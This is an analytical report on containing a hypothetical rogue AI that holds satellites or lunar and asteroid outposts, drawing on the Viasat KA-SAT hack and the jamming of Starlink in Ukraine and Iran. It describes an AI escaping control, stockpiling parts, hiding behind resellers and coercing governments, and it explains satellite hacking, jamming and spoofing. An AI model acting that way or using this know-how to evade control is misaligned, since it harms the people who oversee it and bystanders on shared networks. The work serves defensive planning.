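# Cyber attack, jamming and blockade against a rogue AI's outpost in space

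## The scenario and the ways of cutting off an outpost

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer correct or shut down. Most writing on the subject is about such systems in data centres on Earth. Some authors have also considered what might follow if one gained machines in orbit, on the Moon or on an asteroid, where inspectors and repair crews cannot easily go. A foothold is a first, small set of machines in space that a rogue AI controls and that cannot yet sustain itself. None exists as of December 2026. If one appeared, governments could fire missiles at it, or try to isolate it by jamming its radio links, tampering with its software, cutting off its power or refusing to launch anything to it. Satellites have lost their links, power and rockets before, through war, politics and malfunction, and those cases are the best available guide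 to what isolation could achieve and for how long.

### Three forms of foothold

The kind of outpost closest to existing plans is a group of computing satellites in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres overhead. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission cleared SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites there under the name Starmind (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). They would fly in nearly constant sunlight, shed their heat through radiator panels and exchange data by laser (Gough, 2026, *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*). *Could AI data centers run in space?* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Google had just launched a first test of its AI chips in orbit. A rogue AI could gain an outpost of this kind without building it, either by taking over satellites that people had launched or by continuing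 to run on satellites where its operator had put it.

A robotic factory on the Moon would use diggers, furnaces and workshops to turn lunar soil into metal, glass, oxygen and eventually more machines. A mining outpost on an asteroid would do similar work much farther away, and could grow out of the lunar one. Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (2017) describes an academic proposal in which self-replicating robots start with lunar resources and later spread to the asteroid belt, with growth compounding as machines build more machines.

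The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its author labels a quick draft, gives the bluntest version of the worry that a hostile AI could gain strength in space. It supposes that several superintelligent AIs coexist, that the defensive ones answer to people who do not settle space, and that a hostile one escapes into space and can gather enough material there to build a decisively large weapon, such as a giant laser or a redirected space rock. Under these assumptions, defence from Earth fails. A commenter objected that big structures in space are fragile and that a defender on Earth could wreck them with little effort, at least early on. The author tended to agree, but replied that the post's argument would still work for an AI farther out. Neither discussed at length the stage between escape and weapon, when the AI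 holds a few machines and still depends on Earth for much of what they need.

Little other writing fills that gap. *AI takeover using space assets*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writing on AI takeover has given space assets little dedicated treatment, though satellites play a minor part in some scenarios. The essay itself covers what an AI could do with space assets. *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the legal outlet JURIST, warns that states cannot easily shut down, sanction or inspect an AI system in orbit. Its argument is chiefly about jurisdiction and does not settle what jamming or refusing a launch could do. Even for AI on Earth, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found little understanding of how authorities could stop a system that had escaped control, although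 the research organisation RAND has run exercises on the question.

### What a foothold takes from Earth

The computer scientist Hiroshi Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) gives the fullest list of what an AI needs to keep itself going. It names 21 technologies, including self-repair, a supply of spare parts, the upkeep of chip factories, energy, and the finding and processing of raw materials. Yamakawa had several language models rate how hard each would be to achieve with full, remote or no human help, on Earth and in space. He found that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century with the technology of the time, though a secondary analysis with one model suggested that AI systems might get there faster in space. These ratings are chatbots' opinions from 2024 and deserve little weight as forecasts. The case of an AI alone in space also assumes that people have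 already solved the basic difficulties of building the facility, which a blockade would exploit. The list is more reliable than the time estimates, and for a young outpost it reduces to six needs.

| What comes from Earth | What the foothold loses without it |
|---|---|
| Commands and data | Direction from the ground, news of events, results of computing done elsewhere |
| Software | Repairs to faulty code, new abilities, new encryption keys |
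| Spare parts and chips | Replacements for whatever wears out or fails from radiation |
| Propellant | The means to hold an orbit, dodge debris or move cargo |
| New launches | Growth, and replacements for whole satellites |
| Help from people or AI copies on the ground | Money, purchases, factories, rockets, political cover |

The three forms differ in how much of this they need. A computing satellite can't make anything, and nobody services it. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* says there is not yet a remotely realistic way to resupply a large orbital computing facility with new components. For satellites, cutting off spare parts therefore mostly means stopping the launch of replacement satellites. A lunar factory could dig up its own bulk materials but would depend on Earth for light, intricate parts, especially chips. How long a blockade of it could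 matter depends on the share of its own parts it can make, which engineers call closure.

No one on Earth can deprive an outpost of sunlight, vacuum, a cold sky to radiate heat into or, on the Moon or an asteroid, rock and perhaps ice. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, lists near-continuous solar power among the main attractions of putting computers in low orbit. Electricity is the usual candidate for an emergency switch on Earth, but an outpost in orbit has no grid connection to cut. Even on Earth, Colgan and colleagues call cutting the grid supply a weak backstop at best. On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection.

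### Where the AI runs

The effect of cutting off an outpost depends heavily on where the AI runs. If it runs in data centres on Earth, it can control the outpost only through the command link, the radio or laser path that carries instructions and software up to a spacecraft. Blocking that link leaves the machines with only their built-in automatic routines. The AI is still running on Earth, though, and people have to find it. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an AI among five weaknesses that could undermine a shutdown order, along with backup power and unsettled law.

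If the AI runs on board the outpost, cutting the link isolates it but does not stop it. It loses access to data, helpers and any larger copies of itself on Earth, but keeps control of the outpost's machines. Cutting the link also blocks the path people might have used to send a shutdown command.

The farther an outpost is from Earth, the stronger the reason to run the AI on board. A radio signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, so an AI on Earth could steer lunar robots almost directly. Signals to the main asteroid belt take many minutes each way, so machines there would need to manage most of their work alone. Attacking the link is therefore most promising against an outpost near Earth that the AI runs remotely, and least promising against a distant one with the AI on board. An outpost could also have a modest system on board and a stronger one on Earth, in which case cutting the link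 would leave it working but less capable.

### Link, software, power and supply

Non-destructive options deny the use of a system without physically breaking it up. Not all of them are reversible. For example, a satellite that freezes after losing power may never restart. The options fall into four groups, according to what they take away.

Attacks on the link target either the uplink, from Earth to the spacecraft, or the downlink, from the spacecraft to Earth. Jamming overpowers the wanted signal at the receiver with a stronger unwanted one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. People can also attack the ground segment, meaning the antennas, control centres, networks and user terminals on which a space system relies, and that may be as simple as switching an antenna off. Distance limits jamming because received power falls with the square of distance. If two robots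 are one kilometre apart on the Moon, each receives the other's signal about 150 billion times more strongly than one from an equally powerful, equally well-aimed transmitter on Earth. A jammer on Earth can therefore interfere with traffic between Earth and the outpost but has almost no chance of disrupting traffic within the outpost. Narrow laser beams between satellites are even harder to disrupt.

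Software attacks enter through the ground segment, a supplier or the command link and change what the machines do. Poor security is common enough to make this plausible. *AI takeover using space assets* collects official reports of unverified ground stations, outdated components, and satellites that have outlived their design life and were not built with attackers in mind. An AI could use such weaknesses to gain a foothold, and people could use them to take it back until the AI repaired them.

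An attacker can't shut off sunlight, so an attack on power has to target the equipment, by pointing solar panels the wrong way, draining batteries, or making a spacecraft lose its orientation and therefore its light. In practice, such a power loss would come from a software attack or a fault. An outpost is more vulnerable where nights are long, as on most of the Moon, where night lasts about two weeks and a factory must run on stored energy until dawn.

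Supply interdiction means stopping launches, spare parts, propellant or other goods from reaching the outpost. This looks easy because few organisations control the rockets. In a conversation published by Forethought, a research organisation, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. But cheap orbital computing probably depends on SpaceX alone, and the company now also runs a leading AI laboratory, as Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* points out. If the rogue system came from that laboratory, the company that had lost control of it would also be the one best placed to enforce a blockade.

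### Why states might prefer isolation to a strike

Debris is the most concrete reason not to shoot at an outpost. Tests of anti-satellite weapons by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued fragments, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that such fragments can threaten other countries' satellites for years. Shooting at a swarm of thousands of satellites could spoil the orbit for everyone. Debris matters much less if the outpost is on the Moon or an asteroid, because wreckage there would hardly affect satellites around Earth.

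Reversibility matters because people may mistake a satellite with a fault or a human intruder for one controlled by a rogue AI, since they could look much alike early on. The Lowy Institute wants crisis channels between states, cloud providers and satellite operators so that no one mistakes an accident for an attack. An operator can stop jamming within minutes of learning of an error. The drawback is that reversible measures have to be maintained, unlike the damage from a missile.

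States also treat these methods as less escalatory. Secure World Foundation's survey covers 13 countries with counterspace programmes, which aim to interfere with or destroy other parties' space systems. The countries are the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The survey groups their capabilities into five kinds: missiles fired from the ground, satellites that approach other satellites, electronic warfare (jamming and spoofing), directed energy such as lasers, and cyber attack. Only non-destructive kinds are being used in current wars. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the foundation's Victoria Samson said that nearly every country on the list has some electronic warfare capability, while the more escalatory capabilities are concentrated in the four that have carried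 out destructive tests.

Countries still differ in their ability to interfere with satellites. Russia can jam both the uplinks and the downlinks of communications satellites, whereas North Korea has shown only that it can disrupt satellite navigation within a limited area, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*. There is good evidence of Chinese research and some evidence of deployment, but no public evidence of use in military operations. All this experience comes from satellites around Earth and their users on the ground. Breaking Defense also notes that legal scholars hold that international law forbids jamming and hacking satellites in peacetime. A satellite captured by the AI would still fall under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so jamming or hacking it would be much easier to justify legally with that state's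 consent.

### The argument that the cases test

The hope that isolation could work rests on four premises:

1. The foothold needs something from Earth.
2. People can cut that thing off.
3. The cut bites before the need ends.
4. The AI cannot make the cut too costly to keep up.

If all four conditions hold for even one essential item, isolation can stop or cripple the outpost without anyone firing on it. This favours the defenders, provided the item really is essential, because the AI has to make at least one condition fail for every such item.

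*AI takeover using space assets* makes the best existing case for the first two premises. In its scenario, a superintelligent AI has gained some access to hundreds or thousands of commercial satellites. Once the AI uses them openly, investigators can see which ones it holds and trace the intrusion to ground stations, which operators can then switch off or repair. The AI's position "can only degrade", because it cannot replace lost satellites while governments can rebuild on the ground. However, the essay assumes that the AI has no robots, factories or human agents on Earth and makes nothing in space. The conclusion does not apply to an AI with a lunar workshop, or with a company on Earth that buys rockets for it. It also does not apply at first to an AI that stays hidden, because people do not blockade an outpost they believe is their own. The essay also argues that covert influence would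 serve the AI better than open attack.

The third premise depends on two lengths of time. E is how long the foothold can keep working on what it already has after supply stops, and R is how long it would need, under blockade, to start making the missing item itself. Cutting off supply works if E is shorter than R and people keep the blockade up for at least as long as E. An outpost with two years of spare chips that needs ten years to start making its own is vulnerable. If it has five years of chips and needs only four years to start making them, the blockade has come too late. The exposure window is the period in which cutting links or supplies can still stop or cripple the foothold. For any one item, it closes when R falls to E. Stockpiling helps close it by raising E, and building industry does so by lowering R. Yamakawa saw the same period as a source of leverage, which people might try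 to keep by deliberately delaying AI's self-sufficiency, at the risk of hardening the conflict.

There are at least some figures for the fourth premise. *AI takeover using space assets* estimates that a complete failure of GPS, the US satellite navigation system, would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, compared with roughly $9.6 billion a day during the COVID-19 pandemic. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communication goes by satellite. A rich country could bear such losses for weeks while backups came into use. Pacific island states and much of sub-Saharan Africa would suffer sooner, because they depend far more on satellites for television and have fewer cables to fall back on. These figures also cover only what an AI could do with satellites. An AI that still had copies on Earth could threaten power grids, banks or lives to get a blockade lifted, and the losses from keeping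 the blockade in place would then have little to do with space.

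## The 2022 Viasat hack

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked homes, businesses and military units across Europe to the internet through a single satellite, KA-SAT. The satellite itself kept working throughout. Viasat, an American company, had bought it from the French operator Eutelsat the year before, and a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, Skylogic, still ran the ground network under a transition agreement. The hackers cut users off without breaking into anything in space, so the case helps show what attacks on the ground segment could do to an outpost.

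### One login, 40,000 modems

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. From there the attacker moved through the trusted management network to the part that operators use to run the service, and sent commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to connect. Starting at about 04:15 UTC, tens of thousands of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over roughly 45 minutes.

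Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, described the hours before this at a security conference in August 2023. The VPN led to a management centre in Turin. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attackers began trying to log in on the evening of 23 February and succeeded after several failures. A few hours later they reached the server that sent software updates to the modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports from the same talk that the attackers disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems. Every modem accepted instructions from the management network, so the attackers did not have to break into each one.

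Viasat's first report mentioned only legitimate management commands. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, doubted that such commands alone could do so much damage. In *AcidRain*, they proposed that the attackers had used a wiper, a program that erases a device's storage. They had found a likely candidate, which someone in Italy had uploaded to a malware-scanning site in mid-March, and named it AcidRain. The program looks for every kind of storage a modem might have, overwrites what is there and restarts the machine. Viasat then confirmed that the attackers had run this program through a management command. Andrea Valentino explained in the magazine Aerospace America that KA-SAT itself relayed the attackers' commands to the modems through its ordinary beams.

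### The flood of traffic

The wiper was one of two attacks. Viasat noticed the other first, at 03:02 UTC, more than an hour before the mass loss, when several modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with malicious traffic. Staff forced them offline, but others took their place, and legitimate modems struggled to stay connected. The people behind the wiper had already spent hours in the management network when Viasat noticed the flood.

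Some outsiders doubted that the flood had happened. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins University study of the hack, told Valentino that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for it, since a wiped modem cannot send anything. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta, who took apart one of the wiped modems, suspected that the traffic was a diversion. Colaluca later attributed the traffic to working modems that the attackers had taken over, which largely answers Falco's objection. At one point the servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, and any modem that lost its connection could not get it back. When Viasat blocked this, the attackers switched to keeping chosen terminals off the network. According to *Defending KA-SAT* (Colaluca, 2023), these attacks lasted many weeks.

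*Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (Slowik, 2024) differs from Viasat's 2022 report on how the attackers got in. Viasat's report attributes the breach to a misconfiguration, while Slowik describes a login, possibly with stolen but valid credentials, to a VPN that required only one form of identification. Colaluca said in 2023 that Viasat still did not know how the attackers had gained access, though it had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw. Slowik also thinks at least two teams were involved, perhaps under the same command but not coordinating, whereas Viasat's report describes a single attack with several parts.

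He considers the flood the longer-lasting and more damaging of the two. That is debatable, since the wiper forced Viasat to replace thousands of modems. But the flood is closer to what a blockade would require, because the attackers kept it up for weeks and changed their methods as Viasat responded. The wiper struck only once, so the company could then start repairs.

### Who lost service, and for how long

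Government contracts show that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "huge loss in communications", which many reporters took to mean that the army could not coordinate its forces. He later rejected that reading in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, explaining that the army communicated mainly by landline and used satellite links only as a backup. Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. The Carnegie Endowment considers some harm to front-line communications plausible but unconfirmed.

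Whatever harm the hack did was short-lived. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) found that the authorities had restored satellite and internet connections within two days. SpaceX's Starlink service then gave Ukraine fast connections that its forces used to direct drone strikes.

Many civilian customers waited far longer. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but wiped modems often could not connect to receive the software that would repair them. Company officials told Air Force Magazine that an update could revive every terminal, but that many needed a technician's visit and sending a new one was sometimes easier. Some distributors left the replacements in warehouses. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 modems by 30 March, yet thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-associated cyber defence centre.

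The hack also cut remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output. In its first statement, published by Evwind, Enercon told customers that a crew would have to visit any turbine that developed a fault, because nobody could reset it remotely. On 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. It took until 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, to reconnect more than 95 per cent of the turbines (Evwind, *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*). Some were reconnected with new modems and others over mobile networks.

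The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called Russian responsibility "almost certain". Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. Russia routinely denies carrying out such operations. The published technical evidence was less conclusive than the governments' statements. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen had only medium confidence in the similarities they saw between AcidRain and earlier malware that US authorities had tied to Russia.

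Part of the delay may have been diplomatic, since US analysts already suspected Russian military intelligence in March. Even so, this was an easy case, because Russia was invading Ukraine at the time and was the obvious suspect. Investigators might need longer to trace a quiet intrusion to a rogue AI, and the AI could use that time to stockpile parts. Viasat executive Phil Mar expects attribution to become more ambiguous as attackers try to frame one another, according to Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025).

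### What the same method could do to an outpost

Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite or its ground infrastructure. They had taken over the system that manages customers' modems, not the one that controls the spacecraft. The European Space Policy Institute's *The war in Ukraine from a space cybersecurity perspective* (2022) distinguishes cyber operations that only pass through space systems from those that have effects in space. The KA-SAT hack was of the first kind. Slowik knew of no public case in which attackers had caused damage by breaking into a spacecraft's own computers.

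The method would work best against an AI that runs on Earth and controls its satellites through ordinary ground networks. It would need antennas, modems and accounts with contractors, and one compromised management system could take many antennas offline at once. Slowik calls ground stations arguably the weakest and most accessible link in satellite communications. Dividing the work among contractors makes them harder to protect. Valentino's sources saw the handover between Eutelsat and Viasat as the sort of arrangement in which nobody enforces security properly. A rogue AI that rented capacity from several firms would be exposed to the weaknesses of each.

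If the owners of the antennas cooperate, though, they can end the service without any hacking. Hacking becomes useful when an owner refuses, operates from an unfriendly country or does not know who the customer is. The last case is realistic, since Viasat sold KA-SAT capacity through distributors and did not always know that armies were using it. An AI could hide behind resellers in the same way.

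Some outposts would also depend on human customers. A group of computing satellites might sell its services to companies on Earth and use the income to buy launches. Disabling the customers' terminals would cut off that money, and perhaps some political support, but it would not stop the satellites or reduce existing stockpiles.

An AI that runs on board and needs no terminals would lose much less. It would be like the Enercon turbines, which worked for weeks without remote supervision because they could regulate themselves. Operators could no longer reset the turbines remotely, but an AI on board could probably restart faulty equipment itself. Cutting the link would make hardware faults more dangerous only if the AI relied on experts or larger models on Earth to diagnose them. However, eight weeks is too short to show how a complex outpost would fare over several years.

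Backup links make the method even less effective. Ukraine's army had landlines, Germany's grid operators had other ways to communicate, and the Ukrainian government soon had Starlink. An outpost with a second ground network, or with laser links to satellites that people had not identified as hostile, could recover in the same way. To prevent this, people would have to find and close every route at about the same time, then keep them closed.

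They would also have to expect the defences to improve. Viasat worked out within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory. It later took over running the network from Skylogic and replaced the entire ground segment. Mar thinks better defences are partly why attackers have since turned to cruder methods such as jamming. A capable AI might repair its ground systems much faster than Viasat did, although it would still need people or robots to replace equipment. For these reasons, a wiper is more useful for starting a blockade than for maintaining one. It could interrupt an AI's control for days or weeks while people switched off antennas, searched data centres or stopped launches.

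### Reversibility and bystanders

The attack broke no hardware, but accounts of how reversible it was appear to conflict. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes Viasat as saying that the damaged terminals "cannot be repaired". According to Viasat's own report, however, a factory reset could fully restore them, and Aviation Week's *Commercial Satellite Industry Prepares For More Cyberattacks* (2022) quotes its chairman as saying the company was refurbishing them. The accounts probably differ because many customers could not repair their modems at home, while a technician or a factory could.

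That difference would matter a great deal in orbit because, as ESPI points out, operators cannot physically reach a system to repair it. A wiper that reached a satellite's main computer could disable the satellite for good unless it kept a protected copy of its software. If people had wrongly suspected the satellite, they would have made it as useless as a missile strike would, though without the debris. Flooding a network is easier to undo, because service can return soon after the attackers stop.

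AcidRain was a crude program that erased whatever storage it could find, and it disabled far more modems outside Ukraine than inside. This gives little support to Kerttunen and colleagues' suggestion that the attackers may have limited themselves to reversible effects to reduce the risk of escalation.

The attack cut off internet users who had no part in the war. Paganini (2022) reported in *Thousands of satellite users offline in Europe following a cyberattack* that nearly 9,000 subscribers of the provider Nordnet in France lost their connection, as did about a third of the 40,000 European customers of another provider, bigblu. The attack also disrupted French emergency services, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Estonia and the Nordic countries called such attacks violations of international law, while the EU said only that Russia's behaviour was contrary to what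 states expect of one another.

A government that attacked a shared network to reach a rogue AI would risk similar harm and complaints, possibly from countries whose help it needed to maintain a blockade. The AI could make both worse by sharing a network with hospitals or emergency services. Good separation between groups of users limits the damage. The wiper hit only one consumer section of KA-SAT, and the government and aviation customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. A network's owner can be even more selective. The Kyiv Post reported that in February 2026 SpaceX remotely disabled Starlink terminals that Ukraine's defence ministry had not approved, which cut off Russian units in occupied territory.

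## Jamming of Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

Jamming requires only enough power at the receiver, not a stolen login or a software flaw. The best public evidence of how well it works against a large modern system comes from Starlink, SpaceX's network of more than 10,000 internet satellites in low orbit. Russia has been trying to cut Ukrainian troops off from Starlink since 2022, and Iran tried to cut off its own citizens in 2026. Both made the service unreliable in places, but there is no good evidence that either shut it down across a whole country.

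### Power at the receiver

Whether a jammer succeeds depends on J/S, the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver, with both falling as the square of distance:

    J/S = (P_j × G_j × A_j) / (P_s × G_s × A_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

The letter j marks the jammer and s the genuine sender. P is transmitter power. G is the transmitting antenna's gain, which is how many times more strongly it sends towards the receiver than an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The effective power is P times G. A is the receiving antenna's gain in the direction of each source, and d is the distance from that source to the receiver.

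A sender can further protect its signal by spreading it over a much wider band of frequencies than the data needs, in a pattern that the receiver knows. The receiver uses the pattern to put the signal back together, while noise without the pattern stays spread out. If spreading improves the signal-to-noise ratio K times, the jammer has to push the ratio of jamming to signal power (J/S) above roughly K. Engineers give such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100 and 30 dB a factor of 1,000.

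Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its satellites orbit at around 20,000 kilometres, so their signals are weak on arrival (*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, 2025). A jammer 20 kilometres from a GPS receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal transmitted power its signal arrives a million times (60 dB) stronger. Ordinary GPS antennas also accept signals from most directions. Spoofing exploits the same weakness to make the receiver calculate a wrong position or time.

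A Starlink terminal is harder to jam. Its satellites fly only about 500 kilometres up, and the terminal points a narrow beam at one of them, so noise from the ground arrives from the side, where A_j is small. Thomas Withington of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the jammer has to be very close and know where the antenna is.

According to The Space Review, downlink jamming affects user terminals or GPS receivers in a local area, while uplink jamming interferes with the satellite's receiver and can affect everyone in the area the satellite serves. An uplink jammer is about as far from the satellite as the terminals are, so it has to rely on a powerful signal rather than on being closer.

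### Ukraine

Starlink's first weakness in Ukraine was its reliance on GPS. A terminal needs to know its own position and the exact time to aim at a satellite that crosses the sky in minutes, and both armies were jamming and spoofing GPS to confuse drones and missiles. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that jamming in 2022 stopped terminals near the fighting for hours at a time. RUSI's *Jamming and Cyber Attacks* recounts that the company then prioritised work on jamming and cyber defence over other projects, including its Starship rocket. Its engineers eventually wrote software that lets a terminal find its position and the time from Starlink's own signals. *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People* (Pultarova and Kim, 2026) reports that Ukrainian users had good results with it.

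Russia also tried to jam Starlink's signals. Leaked US military documents suggest that it used at least three installations of Tobol, a system originally built to protect Russian satellites from jamming, against Starlink over eastern Ukraine, according to *Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds*. Volodymyr Stepanets, who has advised the Ukrainian military on Starlink, writes that attempts to jam the terminals' reception in 2022 and 2023 had only minor, local effects.

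Accounts of the next attempt, in May 2024, conflict. Starlink stopped working for members of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade shortly before Russian troops crossed the border north of Kharkiv, according to a New York Times report summarised in UNN's *Russia uses advanced jamming techniques to disable Starlink*. Stepanets, who has worked with SpaceX on countermeasures and is not neutral, maintains that connections kept working that spring even where the new Russian equipment was most effective. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, however, lists Kharkiv in 2024 as the first real case of suppression. He adds that Ukrainian forces soon found and destroyed the jammer, and that Russia made no large-scale attempt to repeat the suppression until 2026.

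The Volna Kupol Garant, a Russian jammer that appeared in 2026, attacks the uplink. Starlink terminals transmit to the satellites on eight channels, and the jammer points one dish per channel at a passing satellite. Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites* describes a system that costs $1.5 million, needs a lot of power and carries its motorised dishes under egg-shaped covers on six trailers. Each system protects about 20 square kilometres, a radius of 2.5 kilometres. Russia placed the systems near towns, military sites and supply roads that Ukraine was attacking with Starlink-guided drones.

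Hunder (2026) reported in *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* that Ukraine had detected about ten of the Russian jammers by July. The best evidence that they work comes from drone crews, one of whose commanders told Hunder that drones using Starlink flew without problems as soon as a strike had destroyed a jammer. However, *Russians deploy massive, $1.5M Starlink jammers, Ukrainians are blowing them up* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a video in which a drone kept a perfect picture until it hit the jammer's trailers. The jammer may have been off, or the drone may have had another satellite or another kind of link.

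Some experts doubt that the system affects satellites at all. Withington told The Insider, in *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink*, that a signal would need enormous power to jam a receiver in orbit. But the terminal's own signal has to travel just as far, from an antenna small enough to fit on a drone, so distance alone does not rule out jamming. The number of satellites is a better reason for doubt. According to Stepanets (2026), in *EW vs Starlink*, a terminal has between 20 and 60 satellites within reach at any moment and is always ready to switch to the next. Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* finds no clear answer to how jamming one satellite at a time could be enough. Starlink can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer.

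Covering a large area this way would be very expensive. Inside GNSS cites a Chinese study which estimated that blocking Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan, about 36,000 square kilometres, would take at least 935 powerful airborne jammers, or 2,000 weaker ones. Covering the same area with the Russian systems, at 20 square kilometres each, would take 1,800 of them and cost $2.7 billion. Russia has nevertheless announced mass production of the system. In November 2026 Beskrestnov said that each one covered 25 square kilometres and that Russia was fielding more and camouflaging them (Mukhina, 2026, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*). Eight days later Ukraine said it had hit another in occupied Donetsk Oblast.

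### Iran in January 2026

Iran shut down its internet on the evening of 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and traffic fell to about 1 per cent of normal. Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online. The service was illegal, but activists had spent years smuggling in terminals, and about 50,000 were in the country by then, according to *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026).

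The Iranian government attacked Starlink in several ways at once. The Washington Times (2026) reported, based on public monitoring data, that GPS interference rose around large cities after the shutdown. Iranian internet researchers also suspected that jammers were being moved between neighbourhoods, perhaps with Russian equipment or advice, though the evidence for Russian involvement is circumstantial. Police searched for Starlink terminals, which can be detected by their radio emissions, and flew drones over houses to find them.

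Reports of the resulting packet loss, the share of data packets that never arrive, range from 10 to 80 per cent. The highest figure comes from Amir Rashidi of the human rights organisation Miaan Group, who said in an interview on 10 January that losses had reached 80 per cent "in some areas of Iran". In Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*, Stepanets traces this figure to anonymous users in Rashidi's network of activists and complains that news outlets then applied it to the whole country. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, also cited 80 per cent on 10 January, but he meant the share of contacts using Starlink who had been cut off at the same time.

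Estimates for Tehran are lower. NasNet, an informal group that helps Iranians use Starlink, reported that losses there fell from about 35 to about 10 per cent after it worked with the company's technical staff. The monitoring group Filterwatch found a similar peak, with losses of up to 40 per cent in parts of the city, enough to prevent video calls and web browsing but not short messages (Desmarais, 2026, *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout*).

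Only one of the figures rests on published data from a terminal. *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) details the technology expert Nariman Gharib's analysis of that terminal's diagnostic records. The terminal lost 20 to 22 per cent of its packets over five minutes, compared with less than 1 per cent normally, and never held a stable connection during 24 minutes of operation. It was receiving strong signals from 18 apparent GPS satellites but had stopped relying on them. Plain jamming would have left it with few or no satellites, so Gharib concluded that someone was sending fake signals. The terminal fell back on a cruder way of finding its orientation and pointed about one degree off target. These data come from a single terminal and cannot represent all 50,000.

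The jamming probably caused severe disruption in some neighbourhoods, moderate disruption in much of Tehran and little in many other places. Rashidi himself told Ruwitch (2026) that the jamming seemed to go "neighborhood by neighborhood" and that Iran lacked the technology to stop Starlink. Pultarova and Kim reported on 20 January that tens of thousands of people could still connect. In October 2026 the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Centre called the operation a complete success, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the other accounts contradict him.

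NasNet reported the improvement in Tehran within about two days of the shutdown, and Stepanets attributes it to new terminal software and changes in how SpaceX ran the network. The company already had solutions from its years of experience in Ukraine and could send them out at once. A capable AI running its own radio network could probably adapt at least as quickly, so people could not count on a jamming technique to keep working after the first week.

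Packet loss is also a misleading measure of isolation. Losing a fifth of packets badly disrupts a video call, but a command to a machine can be very short, and the sender can repeat it. If 80 per cent of packets disappear at random, a one-packet command sent 20 times still has a 99 per cent chance of arriving at least once. Jamming as severe as the worst reported in Iran would hardly interfere with an AI's orders to an outpost, though it would slow large data transfers.

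### The war of February to April 2026

Iran cut off the internet again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. By 12 April the blackout had passed 1,032 hours. Officials spent the second half of March closing the remaining gaps in access, according to Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026).

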